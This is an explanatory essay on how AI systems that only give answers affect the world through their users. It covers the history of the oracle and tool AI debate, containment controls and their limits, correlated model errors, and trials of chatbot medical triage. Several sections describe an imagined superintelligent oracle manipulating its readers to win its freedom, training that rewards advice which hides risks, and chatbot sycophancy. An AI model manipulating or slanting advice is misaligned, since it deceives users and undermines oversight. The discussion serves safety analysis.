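# How AI systems that only give answers and advice affect the world through the people who use them

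## How a system that only answers questions affects the world

An answer-only system is an AI system whose only output is text or speech addressed to a person. It has no tools and controls no other machine. A chatbot that explains a tax rule or suggests a dose of medicine qualifies, provided nothing happens until somebody reads the reply. An AI agent does not, because it also sends emails, runs programs or moves money. Writers on AI safety use the word "oracle" for a system designed only to answer questions. They usually mean a superintelligent machine, but the term also covers simpler ones. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), which summarizes part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the calculator as an example of a narrow oracle.

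A system that only answers questions still affects the world, because people read its answers and act on them. A system's action channel is the route by which its output changes the world, and in this case the channel is the people who read its answers. Its scope of action is the range of events it can bring about, directly or through others. People have argued for about twenty years over how much restricting a system to text shrinks that scope.

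### Why limit an AI to answers

LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits Bostrom with the name for systems that only answer questions, and he gave an early reason to build one. Whoever builds a machine far more capable than people has to specify its goal, and a full statement of what humanity values is very hard to write. In *Re: Passive AI*, an email to a mailing list, Bostrom (2005) suggested that a narrower goal looks easier to specify, such as finding the most accurate answer within five seconds, using only specified circuits and sources, and printing it on ten pages. People could then ask for cancer drugs, or for advice on how to build more ambitious AI safely, before they let any AI act by itself.

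Michael Wilson raised the main objection, that someone who asks an oracle for a plan and carries it out lets the machine reshape the world through them. Bostrom agreed that the people asking the questions would be very powerful and that someone would have to keep terrorists from using the oracle, but he replied that the same problem arises with whoever controls the first very capable AI, whatever its design.

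A second version of the idea came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) used Google Maps as the model. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver follows it, changes the settings or ignores it. Karnofsky split such software into two steps. The first calculates which action would score highest on some measure. In the second, a "tool" summarises the calculation for the user, while an "agent" carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the steps, so they can build software that only summarises. Karnofsky thought a tool was different in kind from a boxed oracle, which people had pictured as a hostile machine under guard, because a tool has no goal that it could advance by misleading the user. He thought it might misread a question and rank the wrong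 option first, but that users should not expect it to deceive them.

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) disputed the idea that a system can answer questions without having goals. Yudkowsky argued that a machine has to search very hard to pick a superintelligent answer out of all possible replies, and that such a powerful search is itself a concern. Yudkowsky also asked whether the machine would consider the consequences of its answers and warn the asker if they were bad.

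In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single machine. Each service performs a bounded task and then stops. A translation system, for example, is finished once it has produced the translation, even if translating very well requires broad knowledge of history and psychology. On this view, a system can know a great deal about the world without having any plan to change it.

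Drexler saw that advice is a harder case than translation, since oracles "inevitably affect the world through their clients' actions". He proposed scoring a system on how its plan would turn out if the client adopted it, rather than on actual results. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the client carries it out and nothing otherwise. The client accepts a frank description 20% of the time and one that leaves out the risks 90% of the time. A system scored on actual results averages 2 for the frank description and 9 for the slanted one, so training pushes it towards slanting. Under Drexler's rule it scores 10 for either, so slanting gains it nothing. Drexler did not expect the market to adopt this rule on its own. If developers compete on how much people want their systems' output, the most appealing advice wins, and it will often be harmful.

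The answer-only design has regained support under the name "Scientist AI", a system that builds theories to explain data and answers questions from them but has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues (2025), who propose it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, concede that its answers can still affect the world by informing users' decisions and actions.

### The argument of 2012

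Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) took the proposal seriously and wrote the fullest early criticism of it. In *Thinking inside the box*, they examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Their argument about the people who read an oracle's answers can be reduced to three premises.

1. Somebody reads the answers. An oracle that nobody consults is safe and useless.
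2. Readers act on what they read. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) makes the point neatly: people consult an oracle in order to be informed and therefore moved, so its influence is "the point rather than a bug".
3. Readers are fallible. They misunderstand, they trust too much, and other parties can talk them into things.

With a perfect barrier around it, the machine can therefore affect the world only through the people who read its answers, and they are the least dependable part of the arrangement. Engineers can cut the network cable and guard the room, but they cannot stop people from reading the answers without defeating the purpose of the system.

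Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, which has a strong and a weak version. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried mainly about the strong version. They imagined a superintelligent, extraordinarily persuasive oracle with its own goals, which would find each person's weaknesses, exploit rivalries between institutions and offer a world without poverty or disease in return for its freedom. Their 2012 argument was based on what such a machine could do, not on experiments. The weak version requires only that someone believes a wrong answer, as a tired person might, even when it comes from an honest system with no goals. Karnofsky's tool, which sometimes ranks the wrong option first, already satisfies the weak version.

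Some proposed controls do not address how an answer affects its reader. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, list several controls: physical containment, removing any means of moving things, running the system in a virtual world, restricting it to yes-or-no answers, and resetting it after each question. Containment and the removal of manipulators restrict only the machine. Resetting the system prevents it from gradually persuading a reader over many questions, but does not protect against a single bad answer. Later designs limit the amount of information in an answer, or have the system answer as if nobody would ever read it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats the 2012 conclusion that isolation offers little guarantee if the AI is misaligned with its users, and adds that access to an oracle is itself a worrying source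 of power.

### From question to consequence

The phrase "readers act on answers" leaves out a lot. For example, an emergency officer might be working late at night in a river town of 8,000 people as the water rises. The officer gives an answer-only system the gauge readings and the forecast and asks whether to evacuate the town, and the system replies "yes".

Seven steps connect that exchange to what happens on the streets: the question, the answer, understanding, belief, the decision, the act and the consequence. The officer may leave something important out of the question, such as a dam upstream that will open its gates at midnight. The system may give a wrong answer based on the facts supplied. The officer may take "yes" to mean that everybody should leave now, when the calculation was about the low streets by morning. The officer may also understand the answer but not believe it. A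 sensible official who believes the forecast might still wait for light, because driving 8,000 people through the dark in heavy rain is also dangerous. When the order goes out, some residents will stay in bed. The consequence depends on the rain as well as on what people do.

Some readers drop out at each step between reading a correct answer and acting on it, and these losses compound. If nine in ten readers understand the answer, nine in ten of those believe it, and the same share carries over to deciding and then to acting, about two thirds of readers end up doing what the answer supports. Readers can also catch bad advice at these steps. What readers do with answers can therefore greatly limit both the good done by an accurate system and the harm done by an inaccurate one.

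The example also shows that the size of an output has little to do with the size of its effect. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, yet a wrong one either puts thousands of people on dangerous roads needlessly or leaves them asleep on a flood plain. A ten-page answer could hardly affect more of them. A message of *n* bits selects one of 2ⁿ possible replies, which limits the number of outcomes it can choose between but not how much those outcomes differ. That difference depends on what the officer asked and how many people obey the officer.

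Short answers are somewhat safer. A yes-or-no answer is too short to contain a stirring speech or instructions for making a poison, so restricting a system to such answers helps prevent it from persuading people or teaching them dangerous skills. The restriction helps very little when the danger is that someone relies on a wrong answer.

### Three kinds of reader

Some people rely on a system only for a fact, as when an engineer uses a computer algebra system (software that does symbolic mathematics) to compute an integral. The engineer decides the purpose and makes the design, and needs only a correct result from the software. Sarma and Hay treat these programs as primitive oracles for a single domain.

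Other readers follow a recommendation, as the driver does with a route and the officer does with "yes". A true answer may still be bad advice. The fastest route is wrong for a driver who is afraid of motorways if it uses one, and advice to evacuate depends on a judgment about how bad a flood would be compared with a night on the road. People who follow a recommendation accept some of the judgments behind it, often without noticing. Drexler would have the system offer several options with their costs, benefits and risks, so that the client makes those judgments.

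Some users want to do harm. Bostrom mentioned a terrorist who asks for the best way to destroy the world, and a commenter under Yudkowsky's essay imagined somebody asking how to take over the world and getting an answer that works. Making the answers more honest or accurate makes this problem worse. As Grace notes in summarising Bostrom's book, people might misuse an oracle that works as intended.

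One person can be all of these kinds of reader in a single week, but the distinction matters because a safeguard for one may do nothing for another. For example, a citation helps the engineer check a value, but it also helps the poisoner.

### Influence, intention and responsibility

People often conflate three claims when they argue about AI systems that only answer questions. The weakest is the causal claim that events would have gone differently if the system had given a different answer. This is true of any answer that someone uses, including a thermometer reading.

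Saying that a system intends its effects is a stronger claim than saying it has them. One workable test is whether the system would have answered differently if its answer had a different effect but the truth were the same. A flood model that outputs "yes" whenever the numbers cross a line fails this test, because the evacuation that follows has no influence on its answer. A system trained on whether clients take its advice may pass, even if nobody intended this. Bengio and colleagues base their case on this difference, accepting that a Scientist AI would influence the world through its users and arguing that this becomes alarming if the system has real-world goals that the influence could serve. Drexler's scoring rule has the same purpose. The client still acts on the advice, but training no longer rewards the system for getting the client to accept it.

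Responsibility concerns who should answer for the outcome, and neither causation nor intention settles it. If the float in a river gauge sticks and the town evacuates unnecessarily, the gauge caused the evacuation without intending it, and people will ask who was supposed to maintain the gauge. With an answer-only system, those who might be responsible include the developer, the organisation that gave the officer the system, and the officer, and the law has its own tests for choosing among them.

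### The human as a brake

The best reply to the 2012 argument is that an answer has no effect until a person decides to act on it, and that person can first check it, take time to think or reject it. Drexler gives the most developed version of this reply. In missile guidance or high-speed trading, the advantage of speed pushes people to let machines act directly. In large strategic decisions, the stakes are higher and there is usually time to deliberate, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Senior people therefore have good reason to keep the choice for themselves, and Drexler expects that they will.

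This is plausible about who holds the authority but less convincing about how well they use it. Drexler allows that a leader under time pressure could scan the menu of options and make a quick gut choice, which is still a human decision but a very weak check. Grace argues that when a machine describes its plan before carrying it out, the description has to leave out almost everything, so a person will notice a hidden flaw only if the description happens to point towards it. The same problem applies to advice. Human review also takes time, and another commenter under Yudkowsky's essay predicted that anybody who kept people in the loop would lose to rivals who did not.

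Whether people catch a system's bad advice before acting on it is an empirical question, and the most useful measure is the gap between how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Suppose a system is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If people follow 80 per cent of its advice whether or not it is right, they act on less of it, but 10 per cent of what they act on is still wrong. If they follow 80 per cent of the right advice and only 20 per cent of the wrong, that share falls to about 2.7 per cent. A low overall acceptance rate is weak evidence that people are catching errors, because someone who rejects advice at random is as likely to reject right advice as wrong.

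Researchers can use other measurements to find where the failure occurs. They can test understanding separately by asking readers to restate an answer. They can record a person's estimate before and after advice and calculate the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the person moved. They can also count how often people open a source or check a figure before acting, and compare the final decisions with those that similar people make unaided.

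None of this helps with a reader who means harm, because that person will use the answers to cause it. The quantity to measure in that case is uplift, which is how much more someone can do with the system's answers than a similar person can do with other resources, such as the internet.

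## How many people ask, and what happens when they get the same wrong answer

About 1.2 billion people a week use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI gave that number on 29 September in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and Adam Fry, its head of consumer products, repeated it in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz in early November. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes Fry as saying that the total had risen from one billion in two months. But OpenAI already had 1.2 billion weekly users in September, and it still gave the total as "over 1.2 billion" in December, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Most of the growth therefore probably came in August and September.

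The number of distinct people is lower, though nobody outside the company can say by how much. OpenAI's researchers explained in 2025 that they counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie. Someone who has two accounts, or who visits from a phone and a laptop without logging in, can therefore count twice, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out. Some users also want more than answers. The billion active users OpenAI announced in July included people who use its programming tool Codex, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

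Other companies mostly count monthly users, which gives a larger number than counting weekly users. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports the latest total for Google's assistant. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* gives Google's figures for the AI features in its search engine, and The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* collects the remaining figures.

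| Service | Monthly users | Who counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | over 2.5 billion | Google | PC Gamer |
| Google AI Mode | over 1 billion | Google | PC Gamer |
| Gemini app | over 1 billion | Alphabet, October 2026 | Rijo |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | Meta, May 2025 | The News in Data |
| Claude | about 245 million | Sensor Tower estimate, May 2026 | The News in Data |
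| Grok | 117 million | SpaceX filing, March 2026 | The News in Data |

Companies' own totals may be too high. In May the research firm Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users, while Google was announcing 900 million. AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, have the largest audience in the table. Those readers typed an ordinary search and got an AI answer without going to a chatbot.

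### What they ask about

Roughly half of the messages sent to ChatGPT ask for advice or facts. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, quotes OpenAI's global breakdown: 28.8% practical guidance, 22.0% seeking information, 21.5% writing and 8.5% technical help. Practical guidance means help tailored to the person asking, such as tutoring, how-to advice or a fitness plan, while seeking information is closer to a web search.

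The first two shares have barely moved in a year. *How People Use ChatGPT*, an earlier paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues with the same main title, tracked consumer use of the chatbot up to July 2025, drawing on 1.5 million conversations. *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, by one of that paper's co-authors, reports that practical guidance made up 28.3% of messages and seeking information 21.3%. Tutoring and teaching alone accounted for 10.2%, or more than 260 million messages a day. These figures imply about 2.5 billion messages a day in all, of which about 700 million asked for practical guidance.

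OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) covers accounts that individuals manage for themselves, and found that users were more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to have ChatGPT produce something, such as code or an edited text. Outside work, asking was still the largest category of use.

The mix of requests also depends on the assistant and on how researchers sample conversations. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations that users had made public, seeking information accounts for 34.2% of requests to ChatGPT, 42.8% of those to Grok and 63.3% of those to Perplexity, a search-oriented assistant. The ChatGPT share is well above OpenAI's own figure of 22%, perhaps because people are more willing to publish questions about the news than questions about their health.

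Health is the best documented of the sensitive subjects. OpenAI says that 40 million people take health questions to ChatGPT, according to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*. Nearly 2 million messages a week concern health insurance. Over four weeks in late 2025, more than 580,000 health messages a week came from American "hospital deserts", places more than half an hour's drive from a general hospital. Without the chatbot, some of those people might have to drive a long way for advice or go without it, so a good answer helps them more, but they also have a harder time finding out if an answer is wrong.

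Anthropic, which makes Claude, has looked more closely at personal advice. About 6% of a million Claude conversations asked for advice on questions such as whether to take a job, leave a partner or move to a new city, according to University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Health advice therefore made up about 1.6% of all the conversations, and money advice about 0.7%. Neither company lists law among its main categories, so there is no comparable figure for legal questions.

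### From a small rate to a large number

A rough calculation gives a sense of what such numbers of users do to a rare error. It has three assumptions:

1. 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT in a week. This is OpenAI's count, duplicates included.
2. 20% of them ask for personal advice during that week. This is a guess.
3. 0.96% of those who ask get a potentially harmful reply. This rate comes from a UK trial of AI advice.

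The first two assumptions give 240 million people seeking advice, and 0.96% of those is about 2.3 million people a week.

The guess of 20% looks compatible with Anthropic's 6%, since a person may have several conversations in a week. If each conversation had an independent 6% chance of being about personal advice, 17% of people who had three conversations would ask for advice at least once, as would 22% of those who had four. But requests for advice are surely not spread so evenly. Some people consult a chatbot about their marriage every night and others only use it to fix spreadsheets, which would lower the share who ask for advice in a given week. Claude's users may also differ from ChatGPT's.

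The third assumption is the weakest because the trial tested one older model, and each participant had a single short conversation with it. Current models may do better, but people who talk to a chatbot for hours, or come back to it in a crisis, give it many more chances to go wrong than the participants did. The trial alone doesn't provide enough information to correct for both differences.

The figure of 2.3 million illustrates how many people could receive a harmful reply in a week. It does not estimate injuries, because many people will ignore the reply or ask a friend first. Multiplying it by 52 would overstate the number of people exposed in a year, because many of them would be counted more than once. For a fair comparison, we would also need to know how often friends, websites and tired professionals give the same people harmful advice. If they do so more often than the chatbot, switching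 to it reduces harm.

Ordinary testing can easily miss a problem of this size. At a rate of 0.96%, a tester would see a potentially harmful reply about once in every 104 conversations. Someone who tried the system twenty times would probably see none and might reasonably conclude that it was fine.

### When the errors come together

The expected number of people harmed depends only on how many ask and how likely each is to come to harm, whether they all consult one adviser or a million different ones. But when they share one adviser, the same wrong answer can harm many of them at once, so the worst weeks can be much worse.

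Take *N* people, each of whom has a probability *p* of being harmed by advice. Let *r* be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if harm to one tells us nothing about harm to the other, and 1 if they always suffer or escape together. Each person contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the total. Each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of people adds a further *rp*(1 − *p*), so the variance of the total is

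*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

If a million people each have a one in a thousand chance of being harmed, the expected number harmed is 1,000, whatever the correlation *r* between their outcomes. If *r* is 0, the standard deviation is about 32, so the total will nearly always fall between 900 and 1,100, which a health service could plan for. If *r* is only 0.01, the standard deviation is about 3,160, a hundred times as large.

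A standard deviation three times the average is hard to picture, since the number harmed cannot fall below zero. A model with a one in eleven chance of containing a particular flaw could produce these figures. If the flaw is there, the advice harms about 11,000 of the million people, eleven times the average of 1,000. If it isn't, which is the case ten times out of eleven, the advice harms nobody and the system looks perfectly safe.

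When people have independent advisers, the relative uncertainty about the combined result shrinks as the number of people grows, which is why insurers like large pools. When the advisers' errors are correlated, the uncertainty soon stops shrinking. At a correlation of 0.01, a million people get about as much protection from averaging as 100 people with independent advisers would.

The correlation of 0.01 is also an illustration, and the true figure will vary by question. Two people who ask one model the same thing about the same drug are likely to get the same mistake. They may still get different replies because they phrase the question differently, the software picks its words partly at random, or one pays for a better version. Two people who ask about unrelated subjects share much less of the risk.

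Human advisers also tend to make the same mistakes as each other, because they read the same textbooks. For decades many doctors told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which raises the risk of cot death, and a worried parent who sought a second opinion could easily have heard the same advice. The case against relying on a single model is therefore that it makes an existing problem worse. A few companies now advise more people than any textbook reached, and their systems give advice on nearly every subject.

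### Does asking a different model help?

Evidence suggests that rival models often make the same mistakes, so consulting a second model protects users less than they might expect. Shared mistakes also limit how much the spread of users across companies reduces the correlation between their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to test questions. In one set of results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

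Suppose two models each get 10% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent and they pick wrong options at random, they will give the same wrong answer to about one question in 300. Now suppose they tend to get the same hard questions wrong, so that both are wrong on 5% of all questions, and that they pick the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. They will then give the same wrong answer to 3 questions in 100, nine times as many. A user who takes agreement as confirmation will be misled each time this happens.

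Different models can give similar answers even to open-ended questions, which have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the replies compared time to either a river or a weaver.

There is less evidence on whether similar answers also make people's own choices more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), about 300 people wrote short stories, some with access to ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories resembled one another more than the stories people wrote unaided.

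That is good evidence that giving many people the same suggestions can make their work more alike. It is weaker evidence about medical or financial advice, because a writer has little reason to resist a plot idea, while someone told to stop taking a drug may have a doctor, a family and a strong prior opinion to weigh against the advice. Uniform answers are also sometimes desirable. Everyone who asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller should get the same answer, provided that it is right.

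### Correcting everyone at once

The obvious reply is that a company that finds a fault in its model can correct it once, and the next person to ask gets the better answer. When thousands of human advisers have each learned something false, somebody has to find and retrain them one by one, and a few are never reached.

For Anthropic's work on personal advice, its researchers measured how often Claude gave excessive validation or praise, a form of sycophancy. They found that the rate varied by subject and used the results in training the company's next models. No profession could review its members' private consultations on that scale and then change how they all deal with clients at once.

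This is a real advantage of central systems, but its value depends on how quickly somebody notices the error.

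## What is lost between the model's knowledge and the user's decision

Correcting a model improves its answers, but users benefit only if they supply the right facts and act on the right part of the reply. So much can be lost at these two steps that a model's test score is a poor guide to how well its users decide. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in a randomised trial at the University of Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK.

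### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about somebody who falls ill at home and has to decide whether to seek help. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-step scale: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

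Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the medical conditions that led them to choose it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site such as the NHS website. Each group gave 600 answers between August and October 2024.

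The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no person in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
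| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that people with a chatbot had, which puts the control group's success rate a little under half. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care. Overall, participants chose it correctly 43% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

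The sixty-point gap between models and users is for naming conditions. The level of care matters more to somebody with a bleed in the brain, and the gap there is much smaller, partly because the models themselves chose correctly only 56.3% of the time on average. A participant who always copied the model's choice would still have been wrong almost half the time.

The second row of the table helps to show that more is lost after the model has mentioned the right condition than before. Success falls from about 95% to 69% when the model has to rely on what a participant types, and then to under 35% when the participant has to pick out the right condition from the conversation.

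### What users leave out and models don't ask

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in seven of those the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left little room for a different explanation. One user seems to have withheld information on purpose, to test the model's suggestions against it afterwards.

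The models made mistakes too. One response focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case, and another recommended the Australian emergency number. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

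Patients often can't know which symptoms are important, so doctors learn to ask. Chatbots mostly let the user lead. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with symptoms of their own to five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead, and the other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis. In the 517 cases where doctors compared the assistant's diagnosis with one the user had received from a clinician, the interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led one. It made no significant difference whether they asked the standard questions that medical students learn or chose their own.

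People also seem willing to tolerate the questions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, had 130 people discuss a health concern with both an ordinary Gemini model and a version that asked for missing context. Participants rated the second as more helpful and better tailored to their situation.

These are good reasons to build assistants that ask questions. But Sayres and colleagues measured satisfaction, and Breda and colleagues counted the assistant as correct if the diagnosis was among its top five suggestions. Many of the Oxford participants were also shown the right condition but didn't include it in their answers.

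### Several suggestions, no clear priority

The Oxford models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

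Some users judged the AI's answers by their tone, and one explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A chatbot's confidence is almost useless for judging its answers, at least when the chatbot rates it itself. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were high, including the ratings for all 23 emergencies that they treated as less urgent.

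The way an answer is put together can make it hard to act on, even when its contents are sound. *CARE-Bench* (2026) describes replies to vague questions about symptoms that mix self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. Each part may be reasonable, but the patient still has to work out whether to take a painkiller, call an ambulance or answer the questions.

In a German trial, participants did not have to question the AI themselves. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, showed 600 people a description written by a real patient and asked how urgent the case was. The participants then saw a ready-made reply from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and judged the urgency again. Ada's replies raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%, while accuracy with ChatGPT's replies barely changed, from 54.8% to 54.2%.

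Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases, or about 70%, so its readers closed roughly two thirds of the gap between their own accuracy and the app's. This shows that ordinary people can benefit from a machine's advice on urgency. It's harder to say why ChatGPT's readers gained nothing. In interviews that accompanied the trial, some people found the amount of information overwhelming, but the quality of the advice may also explain some of the difference.

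### Testing health assistants on urgency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 patient descriptions, each in 16 variants. The assistant had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. It rated 51.6% of the emergencies too low and 64.8% of the non-urgent cases too high.

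The first figure rests on only four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health never rated the emergency too low. The figure therefore doesn't show that it misses half of all emergencies.

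Another of the results worries me less for its size than for its

 oddity.

One case described a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description gave only symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also included normal blood test results. Adding details to a question can therefore do as much harm as omitting them.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 descriptions to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the original format, the models rated the urgency too low in 17% of their responses to emergencies. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions in a patient's words and let the models answer in prose, the figure rose to 50%. When the models had to answer the rewritten descriptions with a single letter,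 it was 21%.

The prose answers were better than the 50% suggests. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't get them. Scorers had to assign this advice a single urgency level, and often chose the one just below emergency. Across all the cases, 60% of the prose answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient had yet to check or report.

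Ramaswamy and colleagues expect worse results with real patients, who would describe their symptoms less completely than a doctor would. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that real patients can also answer follow-up questions, which neither test allowed. Both arguments are plausible, but neither test included real patients, so we can't tell from them which is right. A conditional plan is medically sensible, but it gives a frightened person several more steps where they could make a mistake.

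### Users who did better

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

The design differs from Oxford's in ways that favour the model. Medical students know what belongs in a case history and can judge a model's suggestions. The diseases were also hard to identify unaided, whereas the Oxford scenarios described common conditions that a search engine handles well. The students had to name a disease but did not have to decide where to go for help. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that doctors can also accept a model's mistakes, so training does not remove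 every problem.

One objection to the Oxford trial is that its models are now very old. A GP who worked on the trial replies, in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, that tests of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. The urgency tests support this only in part, because they examine the models' own errors, not what happens when members of the public talk to them. Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models will help real users or widen the gap between model and user.

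A Chinese trial could help show what is lost between a model's knowledge and a user's decision. According to Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 adults judged a medical case, consulted either a DeepSeek model or a search engine, and judged the case again. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

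### Why simulated patients are poor substitutes

Developers would like to find these failures without recruiting thousands of people, but exam questions don't reveal them. Bean and colleagues tested their three models on 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, told to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the real participants on both. They were also much too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about the level of care. Their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios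 real people would find hard, and did not predict this at all for naming conditions.

The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but its set-up suggests some possible ones. Ten copies of one model with the same instructions are much more alike than ten members of the public. A language model also writes tidy descriptions, reads the whole reply and remembers the earlier paragraphs when it reaches the later ones, and the human participants lost information at each of these steps.

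*Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) reports that its system followed doctors' flowcharts with 99.1% accuracy in simulated conversations. Such a test can show that the software works as designed, and failing it is a good reason to stop, but passing it is little evidence of what patients will do.

In *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), Bean, Rocher and colleagues want developers to test with real users before release, much as drug companies run clinical trials. Expense and delay are weak reasons not to, since the Oxford participants received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in all, and data collection took less than eight weeks. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest a cheaper intermediate step, where researchers script the patient's answers in advance so that a model can ask questions before anyone scores its advice.

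### Harmful advice gets lost too

This process is the same when the advice is harmful. Someone who wants to hurt people also has to supply the right details, pick the workable suggestion out of several, and follow it correctly. A novice may well fail at one of these steps, so laboratory trials with novices can produce different results from tests of what a model knows.

This loss is a poor safeguard against bad advice. The Oxford participants were only slightly more likely to keep a right suggestion than a wrong one, so the loss removes some bad advice but nearly as large a share of the good. Misreading or forgetting part of good advice can also make it harmful, as when a patient remembers "check your glucose" but forgets the instruction to go to hospital if it is high.

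The participants also had little reason to persist, since they were deciding about invented symptoms for a small fee. A person with a strong motive can come back the next evening, explain what went wrong and ask again, filling in many of the details missing from the first question. Expertise probably helps too, as it seems to have helped the medical students. Skilled and persistent people, who could already do the most harm, are therefore likely to lose the least between getting an answer and acting on it.

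## How often people follow AI advice, and how this is measured

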